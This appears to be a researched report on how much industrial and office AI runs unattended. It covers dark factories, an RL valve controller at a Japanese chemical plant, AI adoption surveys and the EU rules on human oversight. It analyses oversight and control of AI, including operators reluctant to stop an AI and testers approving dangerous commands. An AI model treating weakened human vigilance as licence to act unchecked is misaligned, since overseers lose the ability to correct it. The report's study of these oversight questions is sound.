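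### A workshop in Shenyang and a mill near Anshan

*探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool at ten o'clock at night, with hardly anyone there. Automatic vehicles bring parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms pick up the parts and clamp them in place. The workshop can run around the clock, and the company has converted three workshops this way.

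A manager there told the reporters that one worker used to look after at most two machines, loading them by hand, and that the automated line has raised efficiency by 50%. The article doesn't define efficiency, but if it means output per worker, removing nearly all the labour would have raised it by much more than 50%. The AI that the reporters describe in this workshop raises an alarm when it recognizes open flames or people smoking. It doesn't control the cutting. The smoking alarm suggests that people still enter the building.

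The second site belongs to Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steel company Ansteel. Inspection and cleaning robots move around two large ball mills, rotating drums in which steel balls crush ore. Staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. This setup is much like the invented gear plant. 武 and 洪 don't report how many people work in the control centre or how often they intervene. A visitor on the floor couldn't tell whether the plant needs a decision every few minutes or every few days.

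### Changeovers, repairs and the last inspection

These plants make very different products, but each plant, or the unattended part of it, repeats a narrow range of work on inputs that vary little. Philips makes razors in huge numbers. FANUC makes machined parts for its own robots, so its engineers can influence the design of both the part and the gripper that holds it. Guanbaoshan moves ore in bulk on conveyors and through pipes, so no robot has to pick up or position each piece.

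Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that across the industry, a cell that makes one part for weeks can run unattended through a night shift if it has robot loaders, gauges that measure parts as it cuts them, and sensors that track tool wear. A change in the product mix, or a single clamp drifting out of position, can stop it. The equipment is also expensive. Firms with steady demand recover the cost, but workshops that make short runs for many customers rarely do.

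Changeovers are the clearest case of work left to people, because of the costs described earlier. Maintenance is a less obvious case, because software could in principle predict a plant's breakdowns. Engineers hope to do this with a "digital twin", a computer model that uses live readings from a machine to forecast wear and order repairs before anything fails. Singh reports that many installations are only "digital shadows", which display the readings but can't act on the machine. If a shadow warns that a bearing will fail, someone has to see the warning and arrange the repair. Even if a complete twin ordered the repair, a person or a very capable robot would have to replace the bearing.

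Quality decisions still need people for a different reason. A measuring machine can compare a hole's diameter with the number on the drawing, but most scratches and stains have no such number, so someone has to judge whether they matter to the customer. FANUC's trouble with visual inspection and the quality staff at Philips both fit this explanation. Late inspection also gets expensive at night. If a tool chips at 11 p.m. and the day shift finds out at 6 a.m., a machine that makes three gears an hour has produced 21 bad ones. A gauge that measured every gear would have stopped the machine after the first, if the chip changed a dimension the gauge measures.

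People at these plants therefore do little of the repetitive work and most of the irregular work. Stephanie Scearce of the Georgia Association of Manufacturers says in Manufacturing Dive that people remain essential for maintaining equipment, programming systems and troubleshooting. She represents manufacturers, who have an interest in reassuring workers, but her account agrees with what FANUC reports about its own engineers.

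### Two valves at Yokkaichi

All the plants described so far depend mainly on fixed automation, in which engineers decide in advance what the machines will do. Cameras let a robot find a part that has moved, but they don't let it choose how to run the process. The best-documented case of AI making that kind of choice is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

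The plant purifies butadiene in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The liquid in the tower has to stay at a steady level to maintain product quality. The heat comes partly from free waste heat and partly from steam, which costs money. Operators had to keep the level steady and balance the two heat sources by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

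Most industrial valves don't need a person to adjust them. A standard PID controller moves a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. That works well when one valve mostly affects one reading. At Yokkaichi, the controller had to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the level steady, even as the weather changed. Neither PID control nor more advanced methods that coordinate several valves had managed it.

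Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, had developed a reinforcement-learning method for such problems with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives an account by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, of how the companies introduced it:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's data, and the AI learned there by trial and error.
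2. They examined its behaviour and sent it back for more training if its actions were hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.
3. For six months the AI only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The AI then set the valves itself.

On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the third step was level 4, where the AI makes a single suggestion and a person carries it out. The fourth step was at least level 7, because the AI acted without waiting for anyone's consent. The simulator also let the companies avoid the limit on learning by practice that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for self-driving cars, because the AI could make as many mistakes as it needed to on simulated butadiene.

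Its first long run lasted from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The AI controlled the valves for 35 days, or 840 hours, with no manual takeover, and everything the plant made met its specification. Operators would otherwise have had to adjust the valves about 3,360 times, at one adjustment every 15 minutes.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The record of no takeovers therefore partly reflects a decision to leave the AI running when people on shift had doubts. That decision turned out well, but with a worse controller, the same reluctance to intervene could have caused an accident.

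A revised version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced the following March that the plant had officially adopted the system. Outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40°C over the year, and the AI had used 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had been running for more than four years without problems related to the model.

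These accounts all come from the seller and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 40% saving is relative to people adjusting the valves by hand, so a plant that already has good automatic control should expect a smaller saving. Still, a chemical company is unlikely to keep using a controller for four years if it often spoils the product.

Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the AI can do to the valves. The plant's alarms still work, as do its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions. Operators can also switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

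The fallback depends partly on people, though. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies here, because an operator who switched the AI off today might have to manually adjust two valves that nobody has routinely adjusted for four years. The staff say they have learned new techniques from watching the AI, which may help but doesn't replace practice.

The system is also very narrow. It controls two valves in a plant that still has operators, with one clear goal and plenty of data. The companies began work in August 2020 and spent about 17 months preparing for the first long run. Its narrowness fits Narayanan's rule that an agent can do high-stakes work automatically if it is not general-purpose. The staff want to use the method next in polymerization, the later stage that turns butadiene into rubber, but they expect that to be difficult. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), published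 by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade association, similarly says that more autonomous AI in robots makes human oversight more complex but also more necessary.

### Trucks without drivers

Mines have gone further than most factories in running large machines with no one on board. The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in 2008, and its staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less.

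Seven hundred hours is about 8% of a year. Much of the gain probably comes from driverless trucks not having to stop for breaks or shift changes. It is a large gain for a machine that costs millions of dollars, but the figure doesn't measure how often controllers or field staff had to step in.

Driving is also much easier to automate in a mine than in a city. The company owns the roads, maps them, decides who may enter and can fit other vehicles with equipment that transmits their positions to the trucks. Traffic consists mostly of the same few journeys between the digging and dumping sites, much as a machining cell may make one part for weeks. People still do the irregular work of repairing the trucks and maintaining the roads.

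### Humanoid robots on the line

Most factories were designed for people, which makes them expensive to convert. Craig Melrose of the engineering company Htec told Manufacturing Dive that many dark factories in China and Japan were new plants for new products, whereas American firms would largely have to refit old ones. Humanoid robots are meant to avoid this cost, because a machine with two arms and two legs might use the same aisles, shelves and tools as the worker it replaces.

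One of the more detailed public records comes from BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI reported in November 2025 that its robots had run there for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, so 1,250 hours is about 125 shifts.

Figure AI's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced 900 of the 90,000 parts, or about seven a shift, and somebody would have had to notice and fix each one that the robot didn't correct itself. The no-intervention target isn't a measured rate, so it can't be compared with Waymo's remote assistance or with the 840 hours at Yokkaichi.

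These figures are a year old and describe a model that Figure AI has since replaced, so newer robots may do considerably better. But the kind of work matters as much as the success rate. Factories already know how to automate repetitive work like loading similar metal parts into a fixture. A humanoid would matter much more to the question of human oversight if it could find out why a clamp had jammed and repair it when no staff were there.

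### An AI agent for robot programmers

AI could also reduce the human work around machines by making them cheaper to program. In the earlier gear example, automation became worthwhile once the engineering cost fell from $20,000 to $500. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, tested whether an AI agent helps bring engineering costs closer to that level.

The researchers worked with AKE Technologies, a German firm that programs industrial robots for its customers' production lines. Four engineers, with 7 to 14 years of experience in the robot software, did six kinds of task on each of two days, eight weeks apart. On the first day, they used the agent for half of the tasks and worked without AI on the rest. They swapped the halves on the second day, which one engineer missed. The head of the team set time limits of 30 to 60 minutes and graded most of the solutions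 from 1 to 5, where 3 meets the firm's expectations.

| Result | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in time, both days | 4 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| How well the solution works, first day | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| How well the solution works, second day | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Code quality, first day | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Code quality, second day | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Engineers using the agent finished the task of writing a route for the robot between every pair of given positions, in both directions, in three of four attempts. With ten positions, this task requires 90 short, nearly identical routines, which are tedious to type and easy to get wrong. The engineers finished other tasks in only one of 17 attempts.

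In the debugging task, the head of the team had hidden two syntax errors and six logic errors in a program. On the second day, both engineers working without AI found all eight, in 13 and 17 minutes. The engineer with the agent used the full 30 minutes and fixed only the syntax errors.

Part of the problem was how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the program. Its first answers were often a good start, but as conversations grew longer it moved further from solutions that had been nearly right. The engineer who used AI almost daily did best with the agent, and the one who rarely or never used AI finished nothing with it. Before the second day, Fares and Herbold gave the agent the manual for the robot's programming language. An automatic check then found 16 violations of the firm's standards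 in the agent-assisted solutions, down from 25, although there were fewer solutions to check.

There was also a complaint that the agent saw only the code and not the real conditions around the robot. Engineers normally watch a simulation to judge whether an arm will reach a part or hit a fence. Giving the agent access to the simulator might solve this problem, but better habits wouldn't.

The trial is weak evidence of what the best AI of late 2026 can do. AKE's customers don't allow their data to leave the firm, so the agent ran on a single local processor with GPT-OSS 120B, a free model from 2025 that is far less capable than OpenAI's current models. The sample was tiny, and the person who graded the solutions knew which ones involved AI. But many small suppliers have the same confidentiality rules and budgets. They may not see the drop from $20,000 to $500 until the models they can run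 themselves are good enough.

### Counting robots and smart factories

No official count of dark factories exists, so news reports often use other numbers instead. China's government rates "smart factories" in four tiers, and 武 and 洪 give totals of more than 56,000 at the basic level, 9,000 at the advanced level, 500 at the excellent level and 15 at the top. The ratings measure how far a plant uses digital and automated systems. A plant can earn one with a full shift of workers on the floor, so the totals don't show how many plants run without people, even in the top tier.

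According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots, roughly 190,000, must have replaced old ones that went out of use.

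China installed 354,000 robots, or 59% of the world total. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists the main buyers as the electronics (96,400), car (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700) industries. Together they took 72% of China's new robots. Electronics and car factories in particular produce long runs of similar products, where unattended work is most practical.

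The IFR also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The 2025 figures below come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
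| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| Sweden | 392 | 26 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Even South Korea has nine manufacturing employees for every robot. This ratio doesn't show how long the robots run unattended, and one robot may do the work of several people or of none. But a country where dark factories were common would presumably have far fewer employees per robot.

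The figures also depend on how statisticians count employees. In November 2024 the IFR ranked China third, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees. It now ranks China 19th, with 193, although China has added hundreds of thousands of robots since. The new figure uses employment data from China's national economic census, which evidently includes many more workers. Measured this way, China's density has risen by 147% since 2020, the fastest growth that the IFR highlights.

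The world's stock of robots is growing much more slowly than an industrial explosion would require. At 9% a year, it doubles in about eight years, while Binder estimates a doubling time of one year for an economy whose machines do all the labour. The IFR expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. Its forecast would miss a sudden breakthrough in what robots can do, but the IFR's members would profit from one.

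## How fast workplaces adopt AI once the tools arrive

Robots spread slowly partly because a factory has to buy, install and program them. An AI model can reach a million office workers through a browser in an afternoon. But workers with access may not use it, or may use it for only ten minutes a week, and few may let it run a process alone.

Access to AI, any use of it, the amount of use and the handover of whole processes spread at different speeds. Suppose an insurer buys all 1,000 of its employees a licence for an AI model. Six months later, 450 of them use it, on average for a tenth of their working hours. The insurer also lets an agent settle claims for cracked windscreens, 2% of all claims, with nobody approving or watching. It could truthfully put its adoption of AI at 100% of employees by access, 45% of employees by use, 4.5% of working hours or 2% of claims, but only the last figure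 measures unattended operation.

Access can rise quickly because software companies add AI to products that firms already own. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gartner forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. A firm could get such an agent in a routine update and never switch it on.

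### Why surveys from the same months range from 12% to 78%

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. From November 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the answers with two other surveys. In one, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In the other, the Atlanta Fed asks executives whether their firms use any of seven technologies, including machine learning, robotics and text generation.

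The table adds two Gallup figures, one from Fortune and one from The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). It also adds an estimate from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which weights the Census answers by employment.

| Survey in late 2025 | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
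| Census Bureau, weighted by employment (to January 2026) | Employees whose firm used AI in the last two weeks | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed | Employees whose firm uses any of the seven technologies | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed | Employees whose firm uses AI to generate text | 54% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Gallup | Workers who use AI at least a few times a year | 46% |
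| Gallup | Workers who use AI daily | 12% |

AI adoption rates depend on whether they count firms or employees. Most American firms are tiny, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employees have 56% of the employees. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 55% of employees work at a firm that has. If half of the large firm's staff use it, 27.5% of all employees do.

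But weighting raises the Census figure only to 32%, less than half of the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. The Atlanta Fed's survey counts a plant with welding robots and no other AI as a user, but the plant's manager might well answer no to the Census Bureau. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report using AI.

The Census figure is the best estimate of how many businesses use AI, and the survey by Bick and colleagues gives the best estimate of how many workers do. The 78% figure is closer to an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work.

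### The trend since 2023

The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice, so its figures form three separate series. The early figures come from Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*, and the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Period | Wording of the question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% |
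| Late 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| November 3–16, 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% |
| September 21–October 4, 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| October 19–November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 25.0% |

The jump in the share of firms using AI from 10% to 17% in late 2025 came mostly from the broader question, which includes firms that use AI only for tasks such as drafting emails. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the second change in the question to a presidential order that renamed AI. The new question still mentions the old name, and the share of firms using AI hardly changed. However, IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now don't know whether they use it, compared with 10% to 11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown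 that the new name caused the increase.

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

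Adoption among workers started from a higher level. The adoption rate in Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers using AI at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 50% in February 2026, but only 13% were using it daily by then.

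The Census Bureau also surveys households, and in March 2026, 55% of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). A list probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. The survey's examples of AI also included voice recognition, which Bick and colleagues don't mention in their definition.

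### Large and small firms, Europe and China

Large American firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison averaged six successive Census surveys up to October 4, 2026, and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50. The gap had been widening for several months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use rose between December and May only among firms with 20 or more employees. AI use among small firms has since started to grow again.

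Part of the gap between large and small firms arises because large firms have more employees who might use AI. If every employee had a 5% chance of using AI in a given fortnight, about 19% of four-person firms would have at least one user, as would virtually every 250-person firm. The gap therefore doesn't prove that large firms use AI more intensively. Adoption also varies by industry. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers.

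Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of several AI technologies, such as text analysis, image recognition and machine learning. The share using at least one rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In 2025 it was 55% among firms with at least 250 employees and 17% among those with 10 to 49. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms and doesn't limit its question to the last two weeks, so its 20% isn't directly comparable with the American 18%.

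武 and 洪 report that more than 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers use AI. "Larger" officially means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Figures in Allen's note imply that about 12% of American manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025, a figure that includes the smallest workshops. The Chinese report gives no survey question, so a factory whose only AI is a camera that detects smoking might count. The two figures are not comparable enough to show which country's factories use AI more.

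### How much of the work AI touches

Workers use AI for much less of their work than any of these figures suggest. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2%. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use it, that is about two and a half hours of assisted work and 53 minutes saved in a 40-hour week. Workers estimated the time saved themselves, and people have misjudged this badly before.

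Most of the growth has come from new users. Since 2024, the share of workers using AI in a given week has risen by 39% and the share of work hours assisted by AI by about 54%, so use per user has risen by only about a tenth. Even that estimate may be too high, because the researchers changed how they asked about time after the first survey. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) leave that survey out and find that average weekly hours of AI use stayed flat among people who use it for work.

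They also showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which of those AI regularly helped with. Based on results pooled from August 2025 to May 2026, they called adoption "widespread but shallow". Two fifths of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents for technical information. Nobody in the sample used AI to inspect electrical systems for defects or to drive trucks at work sites, though some of these tasks had only a few dozen responses.

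Even in software, where 79% of developers used generative AI, only 55% of people who design websites or web applications used it for that task. These averages include some very heavy users, such as the developers who declined to work without AI in METR's experiment. Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users apply AI to more kinds of task, which suggests that people will use it more as they learn. But hours of use have stayed flat, which is a reason to doubt that this is happening quickly.

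*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

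### Handing over whole tasks

None of these surveys covers unattended operation. The closest data come from questions the Census Bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common.

AI mostly helped people with tasks rather than taking the tasks over. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of firms used AI only to augment tasks. According to TechInformed, this is a share of the firms that reported any effect on tasks, not of all firms. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. If, for example, a quarter of all firms had seen some effect, at most 8.5% of all firms would have replaced any tasks, and about 2.5% would have replaced more than a small number.

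Job cuts seem to be linked more to AI that firms introduce than to AI that workers take up themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations around it. Once the analysis accounted for this, workers' own use of AI for tasks had no significant link to cuts. This is only a correlation, and just 2% of firms reported any cuts. Still, it is a reason to track how many firms redesign a process around AI, which the usual adoption rate doesn't measure.

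Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, suggests that businesses that build AI into their own software delegate much more to it. Its September 2025 report classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. Automation here means giving Claude a task with little further input beyond requests such as "make it more casual", though someone may still check the result. Businesses that use the API also tend to be those with work to automate.

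In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the difference arose because people make different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegate more of the same kind of work. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

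Claude Code sessions more often run on Anthropic's strongest models, but a 0.26-point gap in delegation remained among sessions that used Sonnet. People who want to delegate probably also choose Claude Code, so the product may not cause the whole gap. But if it causes even part of it, switching software could quickly increase delegation without any improvement in the AI. This supports the view that automation will be rapid, because habits that look slow to change may partly result from using a chat window.

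The national surveys therefore show that the use of AI tools is spreading and that AI is replacing tasks to a small extent. They don't show that unattended operation is spreading, but it wouldn't appear in the results if it were concentrated in a few firms. Someone who generates a blog post with one prompt and reads it before publishing is still reviewing the AI's work.

### What stops firms from using the agents they have tested

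For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They graded each company by its most advanced routine use of AI.

| Level | What the AI does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individuals use their own tools | 0 |
| 1 | Assistants that the company provides | 7 |
| 2 | Agents do specific, limited tasks | 4 |
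| 3 | Several agents share work under a person's direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had tested more advanced agents than they used in production, and the researchers asked what held them back. The interviews pointed to four barriers:

- **Scattered information.** The facts an agent needs are spread over code, requirements, regulations and documents that different departments maintain. One participant called comparing agents with developers unfair because the agents "do not have all the information".
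- **Proprietary material.** Models know little about a company's own programming languages, hardware and internal terms.
- **Unpredictable output.** Tests catch some errors, but they can't establish that the code does what its author meant. Safety rules may also require a company to document a tool's weaknesses before using it, which is hard when the same request can produce different results.
- **Confidentiality.** As at AKE Technologies, some data can't leave the premises, which often means using weaker models.

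The barriers reinforce one another. A weaker model, for example, handles unfamiliar code less well, so its work needs more checking. One company with its own languages and hardware partly addressed this by giving locally run agents a searchable store of internal documents. The agents reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. But engineers had to keep updating the store as the code changed, and the company still didn't let agents run the process from start to finish.

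Every company at level 2 required a person to at least verify the agents' output, and one that makes safety-regulated products required two people to review code. The single company at level 3 had little old software and kept its work on one cloud platform, but its agents' output still needed human judgement.

Better models should help with unfamiliar material, and cheaper ones should help companies that run their own models. But a more capable model won't by itself gather a company's scattered records or satisfy a safety inspector. The researchers recruited a small sample through professional networks, and StrongDM's software factory shows that a few firms elsewhere have gone further. The study is therefore better evidence of what the barriers are than of how many firms face them.

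Other work also finds that agents operate with limited autonomy. TinyFish cites a study of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Su and colleagues draw on 138 conference talks given between September 2024 and September 2025 to describe teams that start with simple tasks and gradually expand an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable. If firms keep to that practice, unattended operation would spread one process at a time, well behind the adoption of the tools.

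### Electric motors, robots and a dip in productivity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why factories took decades to benefit from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to every machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came after each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey plants and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so owners often waited until they built a new one.

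According to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. By another measure, which probably counts only electricity that factories bought from outside, electricity rose from 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929. Robots have spread even more slowly. The first industrial robot started work in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of American manufacturing plants used any.

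AI is likely to spread faster at first than motors or robots did, because it needs no new building and office workers can start using it without asking an engineer. But the horsepower figures measure how much of the power was electric, not how many factories used any electricity. A factory with one electric fan would barely affect them, whereas a firm where one person used a chatbot last week may count as an AI user. The fairest comparison for electricity's 53% is therefore the 6.3% of working hours that AI assists, not the 25% of firms or 45% of workers that use it.

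Reorganization can also hurt a firm's performance before improving it. McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census data from 2017 and 2021 to study manufacturers. Plants that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, while those that had adopted it before 2017 grew faster over time if they survived. Economists call this dip and later rise a J-curve.

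The losses fell mainly on older businesses, and about a third of the loss among older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. A firm that treats AI as a reason to drop its old controls may therefore add to the losses from adoption itself. The data predate current AI agents, which may be easier to install, but a plant manager still has to fit them into existing routines. A temporary dip in productivity also makes early results a poor guide to later ones. For the nine in ten executives who report no effect on productivity, AI might have failed to help, or the disruption of reorganizing might have cancelled out its gains so far.

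### The adoption curve and its ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly because few people have seen the technology work, speeds up as users show others, and slows when few potential users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the share that has adopted at time t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r sets the speed, and m is the time when adoption reaches half of K. Under this formula, the ratio of adopters to remaining potential adopters grows by the same factor every year.

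Suppose adoption rises from 10% to 50% in three years, and everyone will eventually adopt. The ratio of adopters to people who have yet to adopt grows ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, or about 2.08 times a year. At that rate, the ratio will be about 4.3:1 after two more years, which puts adoption at 81%.

If only 60% can ever adopt, perhaps because the other 40% do work the technology can't help with, the ratio starts at 10 to 50 and reaches 50 to 10, a 25-fold increase. Two years later, adoption is only 59%. The two forecasts use the same two observations and differ by 22 points only because they assume different ceilings.

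Forecasts based on the Census figures also depend on the assumed ceiling. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in about eleven months. If all firms eventually use it, the share will pass 35% in October 2027 and 50% around the end of 2028. If the ceiling is 40%, the share will be about 32% and 36% on those dates. The two paths are less than four points apart after a year, so it will take a while to tell which is right. The ceiling may also rise as AI improves, which the formula doesn't account for.

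Measuring the depth of adoption gives a later date. If the share of working hours that AI assists keeps growing as it has since 2024, with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach half in the mid-2030s. That would still be roughly twice as fast as the electrification of factories. Nobody can yet project the growth of unattended operation, because that takes at least two measurements and the national surveys haven't made one. The Census Bureau could start by asking firms whether any process ran for a full working day with nobody approving or watching it.

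## How laws, liability and failures keep or restore human oversight

Safety rules were one reason companies tested AI agents without putting them into production. A law can require human oversight, or it can make a firm pay for the harm its machines cause and let the firm decide whether a supervisor is worth the cost. The European Union (EU) has passed laws of both types, but most of their provisions on oversight were not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

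| EU law | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, for listed uses such as hiring and power supply | Requires developers to make high-risk AI open to human oversight | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | The same | From August 2, 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Sets safety rules for machines, including autonomous ones | From January 20, 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2, 2028 |
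| Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software | To products that reach the market after December 8, 2026 |

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 covers only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

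- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. It doesn't require anyone to approve each action or watch continuously. It sets a fixed procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

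If the AI in the hypothetical gear plant were high-risk, a control room with working stop buttons would probably be enough. Sending both operators home for the night would be harder to defend, though the company might argue that someone on call could stop the machines in time.

The law can give people the power to intervene, but it can't ensure that they notice when to use it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they approved most of them.

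### Which systems the rule covers

Much of the AI in offices and factories falls outside Article 14. The Act's high-risk class covers both listed uses, such as managing workers or running essential infrastructure, and "safety components" of certain products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only to automate work, improve performance or add convenience no longer counts as having a safety function, though it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

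The examples in the table come from the European Commission's draft guidance, in *Critical Infrastructure* and a companion page on employment.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the most important shifts to the workers it scores highest | Yes | It affects pay and access to work |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and equipment |
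| Monitors a power grid to support decisions about shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
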